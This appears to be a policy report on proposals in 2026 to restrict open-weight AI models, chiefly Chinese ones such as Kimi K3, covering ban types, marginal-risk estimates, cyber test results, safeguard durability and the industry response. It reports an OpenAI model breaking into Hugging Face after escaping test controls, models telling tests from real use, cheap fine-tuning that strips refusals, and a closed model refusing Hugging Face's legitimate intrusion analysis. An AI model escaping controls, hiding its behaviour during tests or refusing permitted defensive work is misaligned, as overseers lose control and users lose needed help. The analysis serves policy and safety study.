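# Restricting open-weight AI models: general bans compared with bans on named models, developers and uses

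## What an open-weight release is and what restricting it can mean

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, and the models of the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Customers can use the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic only through a hosted service. Many businesses prefer open models because they tend to cost less and because a business can adapt them and run them on its own machines. Governments worry about this openness because a developer who has published a model no longer controls who uses it or for what. In 2026 this worry led to a dispute in Washington over whether to restrict open-weight models, chiefly Chinese ones, and whether to do so with a rule for a whole category or by naming particular models, developers or uses.

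### Weights, and what "open" means

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the architecture, the plan for how a computer combines those numbers, they make a working copy of the model. Kimi K3, the model that set off the 2026 dispute, has 2.8 trillion weights. Its developer, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, put them on Hugging Face, a public repository for models. They take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about such releases, so they fit on a portable hard drive. Running the model takes far more hardware than storing it, so a business without many specialised chips will normally pay a hosting company to run it.

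Most open-weight models are not fully open source, though people often call them that. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) count a model as open-weight if the public can download its parameters, and they observe that most frontier releases leave out the training data and training code. (Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.) Someone who has only the weights can run and modify the model but cannot retrain it from scratch or look up what it was trained on. Open-weight releases can also come with conditions. Willison reports that Kimi K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.

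A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject, and both sides of the 2026 dispute accept it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a public letter signed by technology companies in defence of open models, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Anthropic, which did not sign, also says that released weights cannot be withdrawn. Access can spread within a day of release. On the day Moonshot posted Kimi K3's weights, Willison found seven providers already offering the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Open models are also harder to repair, because the developer can only publish a new version and hope that people switch to it, whereas the host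 of a closed model can correct a fault for every customer at once.

### What happens to a model after release

Few popular models stay unchanged after release. The most common change is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning can improve a model. In *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than the earlier Kimi K3. The two models are the same size, but K3.1 Pro had extra training on top of the original. Other companies fine-tune models too. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

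Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, the trained refusals that keep it from helping with harm. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, put the cost of doing this to a leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Tse and colleagues, however, think the largest models require enough hardware and skill to limit the risk mainly to well-resourced actors. If the committee's figure is right, skill is probably a larger obstacle than hardware. Tse and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened the safeguards.

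Compression makes a model smaller, usually by storing each weight less precisely. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model at 56.9 gibibytes with sixteen bits per weight and 29.0 with eight. The compressed model behaves much like the original, but a check for exact copies of the original file would miss it. Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same design. The simplest method averages the weights of two models, so that each new weight is *a* times the weight in one model plus (1 − *a*) times the corresponding weight in the other, with *a* between 0 and 1. The two original models may come from different developers in different countries.

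Fine-tuned, compressed and merged models are all derivatives, since their weights come from the weights of other models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, which copies behaviour without copying any weights. Even a closed model can be distilled, because the developer only needs a way to ask it questions. Some models are both derivatives and distilled. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is also among the models in the energy paper, by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of its own R1. A ban on either company's models would therefore have to specify whether it covers this one.

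### The dispute of July and August 2026

The idea of restricting Chinese models was about a year old when it became public. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered in 2025 putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, a list of foreign parties with whom Americans need a licence to do certain business. Security agencies had considered an advisory against Chinese models. The White House had looked at an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Commerce had also circulated draft supply-chain rules. Officials who feared harm to innovation blocked all four measures.

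Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) places it very near the frontier at release, second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work. Sources disagree about its price. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes it as dramatically cheaper than comparable American models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* finds that Moonshot did not price it as a discount substitute, charging $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output. The launch revived the shelved plans, and by July 20 Axios was reporting signs of a possible ban.

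Over the next few days, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale, while praising ordinary distillation as part of open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. Moonshot denied distilling other models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by Just Security, thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late to have contributed to Kimi K3's training. On July 23, in the same week, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, published a joint evaluation that rated Kimi K3's ability in cyberattacks significantly below that of other frontier models. The official complaint at this point was therefore mostly about theft, and the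 government's own testing offered little support for arguing that the model was dangerous.

The industry letter, which asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, appeared on July 24 with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta among the first signatories. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. By August 3, more than 270 organisations had signed. On July 27, Moonshot published the weights, and Anthropic published a statement opposing a ban on open-weight models as a category and asking for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

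The New York Times reported around then that the White House favoured bans on specific models over a blanket ban, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* summarises the report. Anthropic flatly denied in its statement that it had ever advocated banning open-weight models, which is compatible with its having sought narrower restrictions.

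The administration then backed off. At a closed meeting on August 4, White House officials told the large American developers that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from the government's new voluntary testing programme, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The New York Times later reported, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, that senior officials had debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese makers of open models. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, they turned to making American models more competitive.

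No general ban has followed. In October the Department of Homeland Security published an order removing DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies, but it doesn't apply to private businesses or individuals (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). In mid-November Reuters found officials discussing whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, with no decision taken. The toughest new measure, in force since November 19, requires operators of certain overseas data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, though some existing suppliers have until February 17, 2027 to get one (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). This may well slow the next generation of models. A person familiar with Moonshot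 told Reuters that Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027 (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The licence rule doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes their plans for AI policy as still unclear.

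### Six kinds of restriction

In these reports, "banning Chinese models" could mean any of half a dozen things, and each can bind different people among four groups. The developer trains the model and publishes it. A host offers the files for download or runs the model for paying customers. A business user builds a product or an internal system on the model. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. It told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved providers in the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The fourth group is individuals who have a copy on a private machine.

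| Restriction | What it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all open releases | Any publication of weights, whoever trained the model | Developers and download hosts within the country's reach; users only if the law also forbids possession or use |
| Threshold rule | Models above a stated level of computing, size or tested capability | Developers, who must measure before they publish; hosts, if the rule makes them check |
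| Country-of-origin ban | Every open model from one country | Mainly domestic hosts and business users, since the developers are abroad |
| Developer ban | Everything from a named company, usually with its affiliates | Hosts and business users, or only government agencies and their suppliers |
| Model ban | A named model, with its derivatives if the text includes them | Hosts and business users; individuals if the law forbids possession |
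| Use ban | A defined harmful act, whichever model someone uses for it | Whoever commits the act, individuals included |

A ban on all open releases and a ban by country of origin are general bans, because each covers a whole category of models regardless of what any one model can do. Bans on a named developer, model or use are targeted. A threshold rule also covers a category but defines it by a measurement, so it treats an American model and a Chinese model of equal ability the same way. Anthropic's call for testing is a proposal of this kind, and so is Just Security's suggestion that any model should have to pass safety tests before it enters the American market. A legislature could combine these approaches, for instance by restricting only models that come from a listed country and exceed a threshold.

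Whom a restriction binds depends largely on where the developer is. Congress could forbid Meta to publish weights, but it cannot stop Moonshot from doing so, so an American rule against Moonshot's models has to restrict Americans instead. Among the proposals from 2025 and 2026, the draft executive order on liability and the ban on cloud companies dealing with Chinese developers would have bound hosts, and the disclosure plan would bind business users. Almost none of the reported proposals would apply to an individual who already has the files. Anthropic objects to banning business use on the grounds that most of the people likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses.

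Some measures may work as restrictions even though they bind nobody. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the US government would create just enough regulatory risk to make every regulated company back away from Chinese models, without scaring off the big cloud providers that host them. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports his prediction and a similar description from a source close to the government, who pointed to procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure. A bank's lawyers might treat an official warning much like a ban, while a hobbyist could ignore it.

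A formal listing can also leave a model as available as before. Axios says an Entity List designation would effectively cut off American access without a licence. But Zhipu, also called Z.AI, is already on the list, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, and anyone could download its newest weights for free in September 2026. Just Security calls it puzzling to use export controls against something that Americans import. Zhipu's case is fairly strong evidence that a designation does not by itself take a company's models out of circulation, whatever it does to the company's purchases of American chips.

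### Four grounds for restricting

One of several reasons people give for restricting a model is dangerous capability, meaning that the model can do something, such as break into computer systems, that would cause serious harm in the wrong hands. This capability can be measured and doesn't depend on the developer's intentions or nationality, so it leads most naturally to a threshold rule. Capabilities can also change quickly. In July the British and American testers found Kimi K3 well behind the frontier in cyberattacks. By September, according to the House committee, an American developer had reported that Zhipu's latest open model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had strictly limited in April because it was so good at finding such flaws.

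A model can also be built for abuse. Someone might fine-tune a small image model to make sexual pictures of children, or a small language model to write fraudulent emails. Such a model need not be powerful, and it would fall below any threshold that a legislator is likely to set. It is distinguished by its purpose, which may show in its training data or its maker's advertising, and the fitting response is to ban that model or that use.

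Hidden flaws are a third ground for restricting a model. The model may contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears, or it may have an unintended weakness. Either can pass into derivatives, so a ban on this ground that left them out would miss much of the problem. In the DeepSeek order, Homeland Security warned that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research the department cited had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems*. Flaws in the app are a good reason to delete it, but they are weak evidence about the safety of the weights when run on someone else's server.

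The last ground is distrust of the developer because of suspected theft, ties to a government, or the laws it is subject to. Part of the case against DeepSeek is that it keeps users' data in China, where the state can demand it. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* distinguishes such country-specific worries from complaints about data collection that would also apply to American models. The worry about data mostly concerns DeepSeek's own hosted service, and largely disappears when a company downloads the weights and runs them through an American provider, as Airbnb says it does. Suspicion of theft remains, since it concerns how the developer made the model. Distrust leads to a developer ban or a country-of-origin ban.

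The word "malicious" poorly describes some of the grounds for banning a model, though people who want a ban often use it, and Zhipu's models show why. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test that had escaped its controls. Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model treated the request as attempted hacking and refused. According to Just Security, the company then completed the analysis by running Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own machines. The defenders needed a model skilled with cyberattacks, so "malicious" is the wrong word for that capability. It is also the wrong word for GLM's purpose, since GLM is a general model that nobody built for crime. The word would fit a hidden flaw if somebody found a backdoor in the weights and could show that Zhipu had planted it, but not if the flaw were an ordinary mistake.

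The remaining ground for a ban is distrust of the company. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, among six Chinese developers linked to industrial-scale distillation, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*. If the charge is true, "malicious" may be a fair word for how Zhipu behaved, but a business still can't infer from that what GLM will do once installed. The reason for a ban also changes what it has to cover. A ban based on dangerous capability would have to cover an equally capable American open model, but could exempt Zhipu's weaker models. If the reason were distrust of Zhipu, the ban would have to cover those weaker models and could exempt the American one.

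## Judging how much danger an open release adds

The case for restricting open models as a category rests mostly on dangerous capability, and it starts from the control a developer gives up by publishing weights. A company that hosts a closed model can watch for misuse, close accounts and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o and restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published a few months later. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not have taken it back whatever problems it found.

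Supporters of restriction also argue that doubt about a model's danger should count against its release. Closed models already have abilities that worry their developers, and open models reach similar levels within months, without the monitoring. If a government waits for an open model to cause a disaster, the weights will already be on thousands of machines by the time it has proof of the danger. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that so little systematic testing takes place beforehand that people may notice a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it. A government that blocks a harmless model can lift the block a month later, but it cannot undo the release of a dangerous one.

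The argument for restricting open releases because they are irreversible is mostly sound, but it assumes that the release in question would add significant danger. If equally capable weights are already in circulation, blocking one more model protects very little, even though its release would be just as irreversible. The argument therefore can't settle a particular case without an estimate of how much danger the release would add.

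### Harm with the release and harm without it

The marginal risk of an open release is the harm expected over some period if the developer publishes the weights, minus the harm expected if it doesn't. Suppose criminals would carry out 102 serious AI-assisted attacks next year if a model's weights were published and 100 if they weren't. The marginal risk is two attacks, a 2% increase, even if criminals use the model in 60 of the 102, because they would have used something else for 58 of those 60.

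H₀ is the hardest part to estimate because it describes a world that nobody will observe. It depends on which existing tools count as alternatives, so the same model can seem to add little danger when compared with the best closed models and much more when compared with the best open ones. It also depends on how soon a substitute would arrive. If another developer would publish an equally capable model four months later, blocking the first one prevents four months of extra harm, which in the example is two-thirds of one attack. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that such comparisons mislead unless everyone uses the same baseline. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't compare models with a baseline systematically.

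Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the International AI Safety Report, point out that small increases can compound. This is a further problem even when every estimate is right. If expected harm starts at 100 and each of ten releases raises it by 2% over the level the previous one left, it ends at 100 × 1.02¹⁰, or about 121.9. A regulator who objected only to increases above 5% would have approved every release, although together they added about 22%. After 35 such releases, expected harm would have doubled.

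One fix is to compare every release with the level on a fixed date instead of with the latest competitor. If the limit were 10% above that level, the fifth release would fail, at 10.4%. But the regulator would then be rejecting a model that adds no more than the fourth did, and because the first four would still be in circulation, the rejection would prevent only the last 2%.

The sum also assumes that each release adds to the effect of earlier ones. Models of equal ability are largely substitutes, so a fraudster who has one gains little from a second. Ten near-identical releases might therefore add barely more than 2% together, while ten that each went a step further could add the full 22% or more. Whether a release is more capable than existing open models therefore matters more than the number of releases. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative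 trend has changed what is safe to publish. That is sensible, although a single developer can do little about a trend that its competitors are also driving.

### What testers found in Kimi K3

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by the British and American testing centres (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) shows how much the baseline matters. Its tests included ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model starts from a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, stage by stage. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model for cyberattacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, while the strongest closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

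The other test, The Last Ones, involved a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

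Kimi K3 looks unremarkable next to closed models, the comparison the testers put first, but it was a clear advance over what anyone could already download. The comparison with downloadable models seems better for judging the release, because the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and ordinary customers don't get that version. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Someone whom the closed providers had shut out would have gained about six steps out of 32 when Kimi K3's weights appeared.

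These tests were small, though. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a path for the attacker. UK AISI / CAISI therefore conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems once somebody has given it access, which falls far short of showing that it could break into a bank. The testers also examined the model as Moonshot had trained it, before the weights were published and before anyone had tried to make it more dangerous.

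Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results from separate tests. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on one suite of long attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve some of them early in 2026, and Kimi K3 did so that summer. The results across tests are reasonably consistent in placing Kimi K3 a few months behind the frontier and ahead of every earlier open model.

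### Training a model to do its worst

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer needs to know what the model could do after a hostile user retrained it. OpenAI tried to find out before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that the company delayed the release for extra safety testing and fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks under controlled conditions. Bengio and colleagues report that the altered versions stayed below the level OpenAI classes as high capability.

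The biology results were less reassuring. One test covered troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already open, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

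Zhang writes that OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities, whereas Özcan and colleagues report that the company found no substantially greater danger than existing models already posed. These accounts can both be true if the increase was small. OpenAI published the model, and the release is an example of the compounding problem. OpenAI's baseline included earlier open models, and gpt-oss in turn helped to raise the baseline for anyone who now compares a new model with the best open one. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

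A worst-case test comes closer to an upper limit on danger than a test of the unaltered model. Its result still depends on the testers' data, budget and imagination, and a later technique may get more capability out of the same weights. If a model does badly at dangerous tasks after serious hostile training, that is fairly good evidence that amateurs couldn't make it dangerous, but much weaker evidence that a government laboratory couldn't. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

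### Whether a model helps a novice

An uplift trial is meant to measure how much a model helps people do laboratory work, rather than how well it answers questions about that work. It is the only kind of test that includes a person carrying out the task. In the usual design, experimenters randomly assign people without training to work with either a model or ordinary internet search. Both groups attempt the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and the difference in their success rates is a direct estimate of marginal risk.

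Such trials are slow and need many people. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with a search engine and a model doubles this to 10%. A trial needs about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A smaller trial could therefore find no significant difference even if the model doubles the number of successful novices. The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who may lack only one piece of knowledge, or about the next model, which may be released before the results are.

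Developers' own tests have mostly been inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Neither result shows that a model has helped anyone. The results matter for open releases because open developers can't count on the filters and monitoring that closed developers can use to respond to such doubt. If biological ability keeps pace with general ability, open models will raise the same doubts a few months after closed ones.

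Zhang proposes that developers state in advance which attacker they have in mind, specifying technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Developers could then no longer present a trial with untrained volunteers over a few weeks as evidence about a funded team with years to work. This would make the test results harder to overstate, though it would not make the tests more sensitive.

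### How long safeguards last

Anyone who runs an open model can switch off the filters that came with it, so only the safeguards in the weights remain, and these are not hard to get past. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's tests of recent open models as largely unimpeded by safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but complied after a few repeat attempts.

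Researchers test a safeguard's durability by training the model further and measuring how much training it takes before the safeguard fails. Tse and colleagues cite work in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's trained refusals. They report similar results for "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Often the method had only hidden the knowledge, and as few as ten training examples on unrelated subjects could undo even the best versions. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models.

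Failing one of these tests proves that a safeguard can be defeated, but passing shows only that it withstood the attacks the researchers tried. Tse and colleagues warn that common evaluation methods have made safeguards look more durable than they are. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make removing safeguards burdensome.

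Even that aim is hard to achieve, because one person can remove a model's safeguards for everyone else. Özcan and colleagues found thousands of versions of advanced open models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. The House Homeland Security Committee estimated that removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars, but once somebody has paid that, later users pay nothing. Bengio and colleagues do think that taking a model down from a site such as Hugging Face is a significant barrier to casual misusers, though determined ones will find another copy.

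### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A more promising approach is for developers to remove dangerous material from the training text, so that a hostile user has to teach the model the subject and can't simply unlock it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this was ten times more effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training. In one study that Casper and colleagues describe, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

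Casper and colleagues find that filtering training data works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does not produce lasting safeguards against general tendencies such as toxic language, or for very narrow scientific topics. OpenAI found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering also controls only what the model itself knows. Tse and colleagues point out that a user can supply the missing information, for example through a search tool, and the model may be able to use it.

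Hacking knowledge is especially hard to filter out of a model's training, because what helps an attacker is much the same as what helps a programmer fix a flaw. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the practice environments where the model learned by trial and reward, but kept general coding. The filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express.

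This experiment is useful because the two versions differ mainly in the filtering. The filtered version failed twice as often, 19% of the time compared with 9.5%. But it still scored 48 points higher than the previous model, which scored 33% according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Without filtering, the gain would have been 57.5 points, so filtering removed about a sixth of it. The scores also don't measure how much hostile fine-tuning it would take to restore the lost ability, which is the more important number for an open model.

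Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability. This standard judges marginal risk against the best model of any kind, open or closed. A developer could meet it indefinitely by staying slightly behind the leading closed model, however dangerous that model became.

### Harm on record, and the misuse of closed models

The clearest documented harm from open models comes from models modified for abuse. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Researchers have also found text models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. This harm has little to do with the most capable models, so it is a poor reason to restrict them.

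The evidence on large-scale attacks from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about what models can do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which researchers used Zhipu's GLM 5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost on the order of $1,000. The experiment had no victims. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, and that this should not count as evidence of safety.

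The lack of a catastrophe is evidence against the claim that earlier open releases were catastrophic, because a catastrophe leaves victims even when nobody can tell which model the attackers used. It is much weaker evidence about GLM 5.3, which had been available for only a few months by December 2026. Smaller harms are harder to trace to a model, since the victim of a fraudulent email can't see which model wrote it and the developer of an open model has no logs to check.

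Defenders of open models rightly reply that criminals misuse closed ones too. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and government-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks, and they find that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. Tse and colleagues note that customers can sometimes weaken a closed model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Misuse of closed models raises H₀, the harm expected without the open release, and so lowers the marginal risk. An estimate that ignored it would overstate the danger of every open model.

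Even allowing for this reply, the marginal risk is above zero. A host that discovers an attacker can close the account and fix the weakness for everyone, so the attacker has to start again. The public also knows about much of this misuse because the companies caught it. Nobody can compile a similar record for downloaded models, so comparing reported incidents would make open models look safer than they are. A closed model would be more like an open one if someone stole its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

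Open models also help people defend themselves, so a release could add less danger than it would if it helped only attackers, and could even reduce danger overall.

### How far behind open models are

How much danger an open release adds depends heavily on how far open models lag behind closed ones, which several groups now measure in months. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* explains one method. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, the research group took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. It then averaged the gaps between the two dates.

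Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones use different methods. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, used the length of the tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The engineer Sebastian Raschka counts back from the day a developer published a model's weights to the first closed model with an equal score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises the results in Japanese. AISI and CAISI (2026) used their own tests.

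| Measurement | Open model | Distance behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, index of many benchmarks | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 6 months |
| CAISI, cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks, in Tom's Hardware | Best available, to September 2026 | 4.4 months |
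| Raschka, fixed index, in HeadTopics | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 days |
| Raschka, fixed index, in HeadTopics | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |

The estimates agree more closely than one might expect from such different methods. In cyberattacks, the gap has also narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. But the gap does not shrink steadily, since Epoch AI had earlier put the average at three months. It also widens between open releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out. By December 3 no open model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap had grown to 93 days, and the newer Fable 5.2 was even further ahead.

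These figures may understate how far open models lag behind the frontier. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, suspects that a popular index no longer represents the frontier, and that averages can hide a single ability in which open models are far behind. The estimated gap also depends on the test. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, while AISI put it about five months behind on short cyber tasks.

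The figures are also for models that few people can run at home. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 has 64 or more specialised chips. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it. An attacker can rent the extra hardware, but a hosting company that runs the model may notice the misuse, as the host of a closed model may. Running a leading model in complete privacy takes a lot of money. An amateur with a home computer is therefore probably more than four months behind.

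### What the gap means for the timing of a rule

AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to find and repair weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The case of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026, suggests that this period may last about five months. AISI could not tell from its tests that summer whether open models would repeat such a jump, but by September Zhipu's latest open model had matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, according to the American developer's account that the House committee cited.

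A government that started drafting a rule on the day of Anthropic's announcement would have had those five months to finish it before the first comparable open release, and few legislatures work that fast. A rule is much more likely to be ready in time if lawmakers write it before any closed model has the ability in question, or if they let an agency apply existing powers when a closed model first shows it. The second approach is workable because the closed model gives the agency some warning before a comparable open release. A threshold at the level of today's best closed models would restrict no open model on the day it took effect, but would start to do so about four months later.

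The warning time before open models match closed ones may shrink. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can manage doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This forecast is shaky because repeating known advances is easier than making new ones, so open developers might slow down as they caught up. But a rule that depends on four months' notice could fail if the notice fell to two months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to a two-month gap on Raschka's index.

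A developer can also give defenders some time to prepare by releasing a model in stages, as Zhipu did with GLM 5.3, citing the risk that people would misuse its abilities. According to Tse and colleagues, Zhipu first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights last. A delay of a few months helps only if software companies deliver their fixes to users in that time. In the Firefox experiment, the attacks worked because users did not yet have repairs that already existed.

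## Weighing what a restriction would cost and whom it would stop

Even a model that adds real danger may not be worth restricting. A restriction helps only if it stops people who would have caused harm, and it burdens everyone else who uses the model. In July 2026, much of the American technology industry argued that a ban on Chinese open models would stop few attackers and hurt many lawful users.

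### The letters of July 2026

Startups organised first, when the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump and senior officials on July 22. Its director, Harry Godfrey, asked for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, signed along with 178 other founders and companies. The signatories argued that a ban would work like a tax on American startups, because their foreign competitors would still have the banned models.

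Microsoft published the industry letter two days later. Its signatories reason that few tasks need a frontier model, so a business can save money by using an open model for most of its work. They also argue that because any company can host an open model, competition extends beyond model developers to cloud services and chips, and customers can keep control of their data and leave a provider they dislike. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that closed models can also be breached, or fail in ways that outsiders can't see. They add that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

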